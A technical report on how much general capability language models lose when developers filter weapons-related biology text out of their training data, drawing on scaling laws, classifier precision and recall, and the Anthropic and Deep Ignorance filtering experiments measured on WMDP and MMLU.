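# The capability cost of filtering AI training data for safety

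## How training data is filtered, and what a flat tradeoff would mean

A large language model is a program that generates text, and almost all of its knowledge comes from the text its developer trained it on. For a modern model, that text includes a large share of the public web, along with books, papers and computer code. Data filtering means removing chosen parts of that text before or during training. Developers filter for many reasons, such as getting rid of spam. Filtering for safety is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For example, a model that was not trained on text explaining how to make a pathogen more transmissible should be of little use to someone who wants to do it.

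Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and text about it may also teach a model things unrelated to weapons. Removing that text may therefore reduce the model's general ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among its difficulties. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering one domain can substantially harm a model's abilities in another.

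### How a model learns from text

Software first splits the text into tokens, short strings that are often words or parts of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss. The model acquires knowledge because good prediction requires it. For example, learning the capital of Mongolia improves its predictions on sentences about Mongolia.

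Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as the key stage in which a model's core knowledge forms. A shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, often follows and uses selected text of higher quality. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed them on 50 billion more. Half of the annealing text was fresh web pages, and the rest was mainly academic writing and instruction-following examples.

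Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. This is the argument for filtering early. A developer can teach an assistant to refuse questions about weapons, but the knowledge stays in the parameters, and people can recover it with clever prompts or a little more training. Anyone can do that training on an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore an ability the developer removed.

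### What a filter does

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure, which the AI developer Anthropic tried on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into kinds, scores every document for harmfulness. The developer drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold removes more, and then trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

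O'Brien and colleagues first screened every document with a keyword search, which takes less compute than a classifier. They had a language model extract technical terms from papers on sensitive biology, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Nearly 92 percent of the web pages passed this search and needed no further check. The strict version of the filter removed any page with two or more of the terms, while the other version sent those pages to a classifier that judged each one as a whole. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens instead of documents, so a harmless article can lose one medical passage and keep the rest.

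Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Suppose that 20 documents in a collection of 1,000 are about the target subject, and that a filter removes 40 documents, including 18 of those 20. Its precision, the share of removed documents that were about the target subject, is 18 out of 40, or 45 percent. Its recall, the share of target documents that it removed, is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. The filter missed two dangerous documents and removed 22 harmless ones. Lowering its threshold would probably catch the last two but also remove many more harmless documents.

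These invented figures are not far from real ones. On a test collection rich in biology, the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent. On ordinary web pages its precision was probably a good deal lower. The blocklist alone removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents, whereas the two-step filter, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, removed 0.94 percent. If the classifier was about right at that setting, only one in nine of the pages that the blocklist threw out was on target. (This is a rough estimate, since the classifier makes mistakes of its own.)

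### What to forget and what to keep

The forget domain is the subject that the developer wants the model not to know, and the retain domain is everything else. The part of the retain domain closest to the target is called the adjacent domain, and it deserves separate attention because damage is most likely there. Researchers choose where to draw these boundaries. Chen and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge of weapons and checked for damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed clinical medicine as a stand-in and treated biology as the adjacent domain. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on English Wikipedia with biology as the forget domain and medicine, chemistry and environmental science as the adjacent subjects. Because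 biology is the target in this last experiment but part of the retain domain in the other two, their results are not directly comparable.

### What "flat" means

A developer can train a model at each of several filtering thresholds and plot the models' capability against their safety. The Pareto frontier of this plot shows the highest capability available at each level of safety. The frontier is flat over a range where capability barely falls as safety increases.

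A claim that the tradeoff is flat needs to state the range of filtering it covers. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Blind guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The tradeoff therefore looked flat between no filtering and the removal of about a third of the measured hazard. Capability could still fall steeply beyond that point, and Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filters hurt performance in natural science. Rathi and Radford, who removed from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, found that harsher filters lowered performance across the board.

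Showing that the tradeoff is flat at today's operating point is much weaker than showing that it is flat everywhere. The operating point is the target, strictness and model size that a developer actually uses. A narrow virology filter may barely reduce a mid-sized model's capabilities, but that would be little evidence of what filtering out all of computer security would do to a model a hundred times larger. Outsiders often cannot tell where the operating point lies, because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out, developers' published model descriptions often omit how much data they filtered.

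### Four different costs

"The cost of filtering" may mean any of four things, and an experiment can show that one of them is zero without testing the other three.

Filtering leaves fewer tokens to train on. This matters only if the developer is short of text, since otherwise new documents can replace the removed ones. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that both models saw the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through their data, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered one. Keeping the amount of training equal is the right way to isolate the effect of lost knowledge, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer has already used up the good text.

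Filtering out one subject also weakens a model's knowledge of related subjects, and a better filter won't fully prevent this, because texts on one subject teach some of another, as biology texts do with medicine. Shilov and colleagues removed only the Wikipedia articles labelled as biology, and their model still got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expect a perfect filter to do more of this damage, because it would also remove the biology in articles on other subjects.

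Filters also remove harmless text by mistake. The documents O'Brien and colleagues lost this way include a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of Covid, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Even when whole-document filters pick the right documents, they discard unrelated text within them. Rathi and Radford found that only half the tokens in the documents they flagged as medical were medical. Better classifiers can reduce these losses, so they are more an engineering problem than a limit on what filtering can do.

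Labelling the data also takes compute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive pipeline used 0.83 percent of the compute for training the model. About half of that went to generating training examples for the classifier, an amount that need not grow with the size of the corpus. The figure is small partly because the filtering tools needed little compute. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was the best classifier, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used a much smaller one. Saving compute on labelling can therefore mean losing more harmless text.

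### Turning loss into compute

A change in loss is hard to interpret by itself. As Shilov and colleagues point out, bringing the loss down from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than bringing it from 3 to 2. Their remedy is to restate the change as an amount of training compute. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve, a so-called scaling law, of the form

$$L = \alpha\, C^{-\beta},$$

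where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the fit supplies. For a filtered model with loss $L_f$, they read off the curve the compute $C_f$ at which an unfiltered model would have had the same loss. If the real training run used $C_0$, the compute-equivalent cost is $1 - C_f/C_0$.

An increase in loss that looks negligible on a chart can be equivalent to losing a substantial share of the training compute. To use made-up numbers, if $\beta$ is 0.05 and filtering raises the loss by one percent, from 3.00 to 3.03 nats, then $C_f/C_0$ is $1.01^{-20}$, or about 0.82. This is equivalent to losing about 18 percent of the training compute.

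Shilov and colleagues report that their biology-only filter had a capability cost of 7 percent on the adjacent subjects and a gain of 10 percent on general ones such as history and culture. Training ran for the same number of steps, so other text replaced the missing biology. But biology made up under 4 percent of the tokens, so the 10 percent gain seems too large to come from the extra text alone, and some of it may be noise that the conversion magnified. A stricter filter, which also removed the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, had a capability cost of 67 percent on those subjects and a gain of 15 percent on the general ones. The 67 percent cost is hardly a side effect, since the filter deleted those subjects. All these figures are based on loss, which is a weak measure because a model's average error on biology articles may not track its ability to carry out a task.

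The alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up to make a model safer, whether capability, compute, time or money. The four costs of filtering are all part of this tax, and a flat frontier means that the developer gives up almost no capability by filtering.

### The two standard tests

Most experiments on filtering measure hazardous knowledge with the WMDP test and general knowledge with MMLU. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The public version of the biology section, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. The questions leave out real instructions for weapons. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green (general biology), yellow (such as expert virology) and red (bioweapons), and ask only about yellow knowledge, reasoning that a model without it will also lack red knowledge. A low score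 is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks what an attacker needs, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

Working virologists also use yellow knowledge. In these experiments, losing it counts only as a gain in safety, and no test of the retain domain measures the lost capability.

The questions are also partly guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and that three language models got half or more right without seeing the questions. The researchers therefore report results on 868 questions that resist such guessing, and on another version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

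MMLU comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) and covers 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, again with four options per question. People without special training scored 34.5 percent, and experts are estimated to score about 90 percent. O'Brien and colleagues group 53 subjects as far from the target and treat high-school and college biology as the adjacent domain.

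The split matters because each subject has few questions, with a median of 173 according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026). For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is almost four percentage points, so a real loss of two points in one subject could easily go unnoticed. The score over all subjects has a much smaller standard error, but it averages a damaged subject with dozens of unaffected ones. "No significant drop" on MMLU therefore doesn't rule out some loss in subjects close to the filtered topic.

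Three questions remain. The first is how large each of the four costs is when a developer removes only a narrow subject, such as the biology of weapons. The second is how much code and technical text contribute to a model's ability to reason, since a broader filter would remove some of them. The main evidence on this comes from ablation experiments, which remove or change one ingredient of training and measure the difference. The third is how a developer should weigh safety against capability if safety does reduce capability.

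## Theory: what scaling laws and classifier errors predict

Of the four costs, the loss of training tokens is the easiest to estimate without training anything, because researchers already have a formula for it. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known version in 2022. It goes by the name of the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

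Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains each term. $E$ is the lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because the next word is rarely certain. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

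### The cost of fewer tokens

Suppose a filter removes a fraction $f$ of the tokens and the developer trains once through the rest. Only the third term changes:

$$\frac{B}{\big((1-f)D\big)^{b}} = (1-f)^{-b}\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

This follows algebraically for any values of the constants. For small $f$, the multiplier is close to $1 + bf$, so removing a tenth of the text raises the data term by only 3 or 4 percent.

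Scaling laws can be used to estimate the effect of filtering, in nats, for the biology experiment of O'Brien and colleagues, which used 550 billion training tokens and a strict filter that removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents. The estimate depends somewhat on whose scaling-law constants one uses.

| Fit | $B$ | $b$ | Data term (nats) | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.212 | 0.0053 |
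| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.186 | 0.0047 |
| 2024 refit | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.106 | 0.0035 |

The refit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which found two faults in the original constants. Hoffmann's team had rounded them too coarsely for publication, and its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a published chart and fitted the law again. Their constants are also uncertain (the standard error on $B$ is 1,293), so the fourth decimal place means little. The law's general form has held up reasonably well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the law's recommended split of compute between model size and data, though a newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly extrapolates better.

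The refit predicts a total loss of 2.11 nats for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so the filter adds less than 0.2 percent. This estimate uses 8.42 percent as the share of tokens, but it is the share of documents. Long documents have more chances to contain two blocked terms, so the share of tokens was probably higher. If it was twice as high, the added loss would still be only 0.0074 nats.

The effect of filtering seems larger when expressed as compute. At a fixed model size, training on 8.4 percent fewer tokens takes 8.4 percent less compute, so the filtered model should do about as well as an unfiltered one that stopped training 8.4 percent early. However, the developer can use the saved compute to train on some of the remaining text twice.

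### Repeated text

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated tokens help. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 44 billion tokens four times over, ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion different tokens. With only one pass over the 44 billion tokens, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss about 5 percent higher.

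Muennighoff and colleagues replace $D$ with an effective number of tokens:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of extra passes through them, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. Making up for the removal of 8.4 percent of the tokens requires an $R$ of only 0.092. The effective number of tokens is then 99.97 percent of the original, and the added loss falls from 0.0035 nats to about 0.00001 nats. The 0.00001 figure is calculated from the formula, and no experiment could detect a difference that small.

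Lovelace and colleagues found that the formula underestimates the harm from heavy repetition, which can make a model worse. In their simplest version, the penalty is proportional to $R \times N/U$, so it grows with model size and shrinks with the supply of text. This product is about 0.0013 for the biology filter, compared with 11.2 for one model they trained, which had 700 million parameters and made five passes through 250 million tokens. Overfitting is therefore a negligible risk when a developer filters a large web corpus lightly, but it could become a real risk in a field where good text is scarce and the developer already repeats it many times.

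The Chinchilla law also ignores transfer between subjects, a more serious omission. It treats all tokens as interchangeable, so removing 8.4 percent of the corpus raises the predicted loss by the same amount whether the text is about virology or celebrity gossip. The loss is also an average, so a rise of 0.35 nats on one percent of the text changes it as much as a rise of 0.0035 nats on all of it, though the first could severely damage the model's ability in a subject.

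### The optimum argument

There is a general reason to expect small cuts to cost little even when subjects do help each other. Let $w$ be the share of the training text in some category, and let $C(w)$ be the model's capability (in this argument $C$ does not mean compute). If the developer has already found the share $w^{*}$ that gives the highest capability, the curve is level there, and close to that point a smooth curve looks like a parabola:

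$$C(w) = C^{*} - \frac{k}{2}\,(w - w^{*})^{2}$$

$C^{*}$ is the highest capability and $k$ measures how sharply the curve bends. Cutting the category by a fraction $s$ lowers capability by $k s^{2} w^{*2}/2$, and removing it entirely lowers capability by $k w^{*2}/2$, so the first loss is $s^{2}$ times the second. Cutting a tenth of the category causes 1 percent of the loss from removing all of it, and cutting half causes 25 percent.

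That much is derivation. Whether it describes real training depends on whether capability varies smoothly with the mix, whether developers' mixes are near the optimum, and how large the cut is. Research on data-mixing laws bears on all of this. These laws predict the loss on each kind of text from the shares of all the kinds in the training data. In Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, the simpler of two laws is

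$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $h_i$ is the share of category $i$ and the fitted constants $C_i$ and $\gamma_i$ describe how much that category helps on the text in question. Transfer now has a place in the formula, since medical text can have a large constant for predicting biology.

Smooth formulas of this kind fit well. *Aioli* (2024) reports that an exponential law explained on average 99.1 percent of the variation in loss across six sets of experiments, and *BiMix* (2024) reports prediction errors below 1 percent even for its worst category. However, *RegMix* (2024) found that in its runs with one-million-parameter models, the loss on most categories did not follow any simple function of the category's own share, because the categories interacted. These interactions make prediction harder, but they are not evidence of sudden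 jumps.

Two limits matter more for safety filtering. When Shukor and colleagues chose mixes for fitting their laws, they kept every share above a minimum, such as 0.1, so the fits provide little evidence about what happens near zero. The laws are also too imprecise for effects as small as those expected from filtering. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) fitted a new law to 64 models of a billion parameters. It outperformed four earlier laws, but its average error was 0.034 nats, about ten times the 0.0035 nats that the Chinchilla law predicts for the biology filter.

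Dai and Zheng also offer a theory of why subjects interact. They assume that all subjects share common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, while their rarer skills are separate and compete for the model's limited capacity. If that were strictly true, removing virology would free capacity and slightly improve everything else. This could help explain why general subjects improved when Shilov and colleagues removed biology, but not why medicine and chemistry got worse. Adjacent subjects have overlapping rarer skills, so the assumption that these skills are separate is least accurate for the subjects that filtering is most likely to harm.

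### Where the optimum argument fails

Standard data mixes are not always optimal. Shukor and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. The model trained on the usual proportions of SlimPajama, a public dataset, scored 52 on a collection of standard tests and 25 percent on MMLU, which is the level of guessing. A model trained on proportions from their scaling law scored 58 on the same collection and 37 percent on MMLU.

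Away from the optimum, the curve slopes, so small cuts have a first-order effect. If the category's share is only 80 percent of the best one, the same parabola implies that cutting it by a tenth does 4 percent as much damage to the model as removing it completely, instead of 1 percent. If the share is 20 percent too high, the same cut improves the model. The large developers probably tune their mixes better than the makers of SlimPajama did, but they tune broad categories such as code or academic papers. It seems unlikely that anyone has searched for the best share of virology, and its actual share mostly reflects how much of it is on the web.

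The best data mix can also change with scale. Under the more detailed of Shukor and colleagues' two laws, larger models that handle both text and images do best with more text in the mix. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that, with enough compute, unfiltered web text worked better than the output of any of the five quality filters it tested.

The most serious problem with the optimum argument is that safety usually requires near-complete removal. At 98 percent removal, $s^{2}$ is 0.96, so the capability loss is 96 percent of the loss from complete removal. The parabola may also underestimate the loss that far from the optimum. In Shukor and colleagues' formula, a category with an exponent $\gamma_i$ below one helps most through its first few documents, so removing the last ones does the most damage. The loss from complete removal may still be tiny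 for a narrow subject, but the optimum argument is no reason to expect that.

### How safety depends on the amount removed

A flat frontier also requires cuts that barely reduce capability to make the model much safer, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In Dai and Zheng's theory, part of the loss on a subject is proportional to $(Dh)^{-c}$, where $D$ is the amount of training data, $h$ is the subject's share of it, and $c$ is a positive constant. This part of the loss rises mostly when the last of the subject's data is removed. If $c$ is about 0.37, like the data exponent in the 2024 refit, removing a tenth of the subject's data raises it by 4 percent, whereas removing 99 percent multiplies it by more than five.

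Shilov and colleagues measured a similar effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, using a filter meant to remove the Spanish ones. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few samples.

Knowledge of isolated facts can instead change abruptly with their share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many the models memorised. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none when biographies made up 30 percent of the training text, but answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly when they made up 40 percent. Longer training barely helped when the share was too low. At 20 percent, a 70-million-parameter model still knew almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues'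 explanation is that a model has limited capacity and reduces its loss most by using that capacity for text that appears often, so it does not store facts that fall below some frequency.

The two results probably differ because a model learns the same vocabulary and grammar from every Spanish story, while learning one biography doesn't help it learn the next. Dangerous knowledge includes both shared patterns and separate facts. If a model learns a fact only when its frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold, a filter that halves the frequency may have no effect, because the fact may still be above the threshold. A filter that brings the frequency just below the threshold prevents the model from learning the fact almost entirely, even if it misses some documents.

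The threshold falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues found that it is proportional to $M^{-1.152}$, where $M$ is model size, close to the $M^{-1.283}$ their theory predicted. A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. If removing 90 percent of the mentions of a fact is just enough to keep one model from learning it, developers would have to remove 99.3 percent for a model ten times larger. These figures extrapolate from experiments with small models and invented people, though Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common a fact is.

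### Why the last documents cost the most

A filter that removes 99.3 percent of any kind of content from a web corpus will also remove many harmless documents. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used has a precision of 44 percent, so 56 of every 100 documents it removes are harmless. Shilov and colleagues attribute this precision to a "hazardous biology classifier", but it applies to the strict filter, not the two-step one.

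The blocklist's 44 percent precision also depends on the test set, in which about 36 percent of the documents were targets and much of the rest was general biology or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist flagged about 69 percent of the harmless documents in this set, calculated from the published figures, but only 8.42 percent of all documents on the web. Its precision on the web would be 44 percent only if 3.8 percent of web pages contained the targeted biology, which is hard to believe. If one percent did, precision would be about 12 percent. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training data, but they expect that their filters removed many harmless documents.

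Precision also depends on how much recall the developer demands. The documents that a classifier scores highest are nearly all targets. Each time the developer lowers the threshold to catch more targets, the next batch of documents contains a larger share of harmless text. This follows logically if a higher score means a higher chance of being a target.

A hypothetical example shows how steep the rise can be. In a corpus of a million documents of equal length, 10,000 are targets, and the scores of target and harmless documents follow normal distributions with means 3.5 standard deviations apart. A recall of 98 percent then removes about 8 percent of the corpus, much like the blocklist. The last column shows the result of applying the 2024 refit to everything removed, assuming a corpus of 550 billion tokens and no repetition.

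| Recall | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Harmless documents per extra target caught | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 | 96% | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 80% | 3,900 | 67% | 1.2 | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 13,100 | 41% | 9 | 0.0009 |
| 95% | 31,500 | 23% | 37 | 0.0016 |
| 98% | 73,300 | 12% | 140 | 0.0034 |
| 99% | 119,000 | 8% | 460 | 0.0055 |
| 99.9% | 338,000 | 3% | 2,400 | 0.018 |

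Raising recall from 98 to 99 percent catches another 100 targets and throws away nearly 46,000 more harmless documents. This makes the frontier slope down more steeply at the safe end. Data from O'Brien and colleagues' real filters show the growth in volume, but not the recall at each step. On the annealing data, the classifier removed 2.02 percent of documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 4.96 percent at 0.0105, and the blocklist alone removed 9.36 percent.

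Even the last row of the table adds less than one percent to the loss, but that calculation treats all text as interchangeable. The harmless documents that a filter removes resemble the target, so many of them come from adjacent fields such as immunology, public health and ordinary virology. By the optimum argument, losing a tenth of the immunology papers should have little effect. But a filter set to 99.9 percent recall could remove most of them, and the argument doesn't apply to a loss that large.

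Larger models call for filters with higher recall, which remove more harmless documents. Gu and colleagues' exponent implies that recall would have to rise from 90 to 99.3 percent for a model ten times larger. In the example, this raises the number of harmless documents removed from 13,100 to about 147,000. A better classifier would remove fewer. If the two bell curves were 4.5 standard deviations apart instead of 3.5, filtering at 99.3 percent recall would remove only about 20,000 harmless documents.

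## Controlled experiments: training without weapons-related biology text

Scaling laws treat all text as interchangeable, so they cannot show how much a model's other abilities depend on text about biology. Researchers can measure this by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes that text. Chen and colleagues did this with text about weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues did it with text about dual-use biology. In both experiments, filtering removed much of the model's hazardous knowledge, and the tests detected almost no other loss. But the tests were coarse and could have missed a loss equivalent to around 15 percent of the training compute.

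### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring a document for harmfulness. The simplest measured the density of listed terms, including the names of hazardous substances. Another used two language models, one of them specialised in weapons text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did. Two more methods scored documents with a single language model, either a large one given written rules about harmful content or a small one trained on labelled examples.

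No labelled documents existed, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a set. Its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU served as the harmless documents, and answers to WMDP questions from a version without refusal training served as the harmful ones. On this set, the large model with written rules had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, and the small trained model had 0.94.

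These scores did not predict well how the filters would work. When Chen and colleagues combined the two classifiers and trained a model on the filtered text, its score on weapons knowledge rose slightly. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. The small classifier worked better alone, and adding the list of names did not consistently help, so they used only that classifier.

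At the threshold they chose, 0.939, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues compare the margins above the 25 percent that blind guessing would score:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model kept 67 percent of the margin, which is why the published summary reports a "33% relative" reduction. If the ±0.4-point uncertainty on each accuracy is a standard error, the reduction could plausibly be between 22 and 44 percent.

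The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. If a model can answer some of the questions and guesses the rest at random, 33.7 percent accuracy means it can answer about 12 percent of the questions, and 30.8 percent means about 8 percent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that can answer most of them.

Scores did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold on any of the general tests, which also covered mathematics and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering raised scores at some thresholds and lowered them at others. Chen and colleagues describe their models only as medium-sized and do not give the share of text they removed, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what model size or filter strictness the result applies to.

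### The design of Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues published far more detail and released their models for others to test. They kept a term on the blocklist only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in papers on sensitive biology. They trained the classifier on 198,184 documents. Nearly all of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms.

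They mainly compare an unfiltered model with two filtered ones, which they call "strong" and "weak". The names are a little misleading, because both filters used only the blocklist in pretraining and removed the same 8.42 percent of documents. The filters differed only in annealing, where the strong filter again used only the blocklist, while the weak filter added the classifier and removed about half as many documents. The weak filter also replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. Running the weak filter took 0.61 percent of the compute used to train the model.

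The general tests include PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. PIQA covers everyday physical common sense, such as which household object suits a given task. In LAMBADA, the model supplies the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
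|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, questions that resist guessing | 42.97 | 33.99 | 35.37 |
| WMDP-Bio, options not shown together | 36.34 | 26.77 | 24.44 |
| MMLU | 44.92 | 44.82 | 43.21 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 76.88 | 75.73 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 54.05 | 47.29 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.78 | 55.90 |

Both filters removed more hazardous knowledge than Anthropic's did. On the full public set of WMDP-Bio multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.79 percent, the model trained with the weak filter scored 41.16 percent, and the model trained with the strong filter scored 39.91 percent. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the weak filter removed 42 percent of the margin over guessing and the strong filter removed 46 percent. On the version in which the model never sees the answer options together, the weak filter removed 84 percent of that margin and the strong filter removed all of it. O'Brien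 and colleagues describe their best filters as bringing the score close to random chance, which is true only of this second version.

A filtered model might also score poorly because the filter happened to remove exam questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model seems to lack the knowledge.

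### Where the MMLU loss came from

The unfiltered model scored 44.92 on MMLU. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter by 0.1. O'Brien and colleagues trained two more models with the classifier applied in pretraining as well, which helps show where the loss comes from.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Blocklist only in annealing | Blocklist and classifier in annealing |
|---|---|---|
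| Blocklist only in pretraining | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| Blocklist and classifier in pretraining | 43.16 | 43.91 |

Both of O'Brien and colleagues' models with the cruder annealing filter lost about 1.7 points, even though one of them had the more precise filter in pretraining. Most of what the annealing filters removed was scientific papers. Crude filtering probably does more harm in annealing because the annealing text, though a tenth the size of the pretraining text, is much richer in science.

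Most of the 1.7-point drop in MMLU must come from subjects other than biology or from noise. O'Brien and colleagues set aside four MMLU subjects as close to the filter's target: virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology. These contain about 5 percent of the questions, so the score on them would have had to fall by about 33 points to cause the whole drop, almost certainly to well below the level of guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also plot MMLU with and without biology and describe the effects as minor in both cases.

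Some of those other subjects are also close to the target. The group that O'Brien and colleagues treat as far from it includes anatomy, nutrition, clinical knowledge and two medical subjects, which together make up about 9 percent of the group's questions. If the filter lowered scores on these five subjects by five points, the group's average would fall by only 0.4 points.

Such damage is plausible, because even the weak filter removed a lot of ordinary medical text. A random sample of the documents it removed includes a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B, and a report on why immune cells attack transplanted lungs. None of O'Brien and colleagues' tests covers medical research at this level, so a model could lose this knowledge without its scores changing. Filtering by token, as Rathi and Radford do, could keep parts of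 such documents.

### How large a loss the tests could have missed

The table lists the estimated smallest true loss on each test that a comparison of two models would detect as statistically significant 80% of the time, given the test's standard number of questions.

| Test | Questions | Smallest loss reliably detected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,042 | 1.7 |
| MMLU, high-school and college biology | 454 | 9.3 |
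| PIQA | 1,838 | 3.9 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 2.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 2.0 |

These figures treat the two models' errors as independent. The real thresholds are somewhat lower because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Even so, scores in the biology subjects, the only check on the adjacent domain, could have dropped by several points without the comparison clearly detecting it.

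The estimates also leave out differences between training runs, since O'Brien and colleagues trained one model for each combination of filters. Their paper's two sets of scores for the unfiltered model give a rough idea of the noise. The second set comes from the experiment with extra training on exam questions, and was measured before that training. MMLU is 44.92 percent in the first set and 45.70 in the second, and LAMBADA is 47.08 in the first and 51.87 in the second. With the second set as the baseline, the strong filter's MMLU loss grows from 1.7 to 2.5 points and the weak filter's from 0.1 to about 1.

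LAMBADA scores are especially unstable. The weakly filtered model gained seven points on LAMBADA, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in its average over the four general tests. But that gain shrinks to about two points with the second baseline score, and the extra exam questions alone raised LAMBADA by eight to ten points in both models, so the gain doesn't show that filtering out virology makes a model better at reading.

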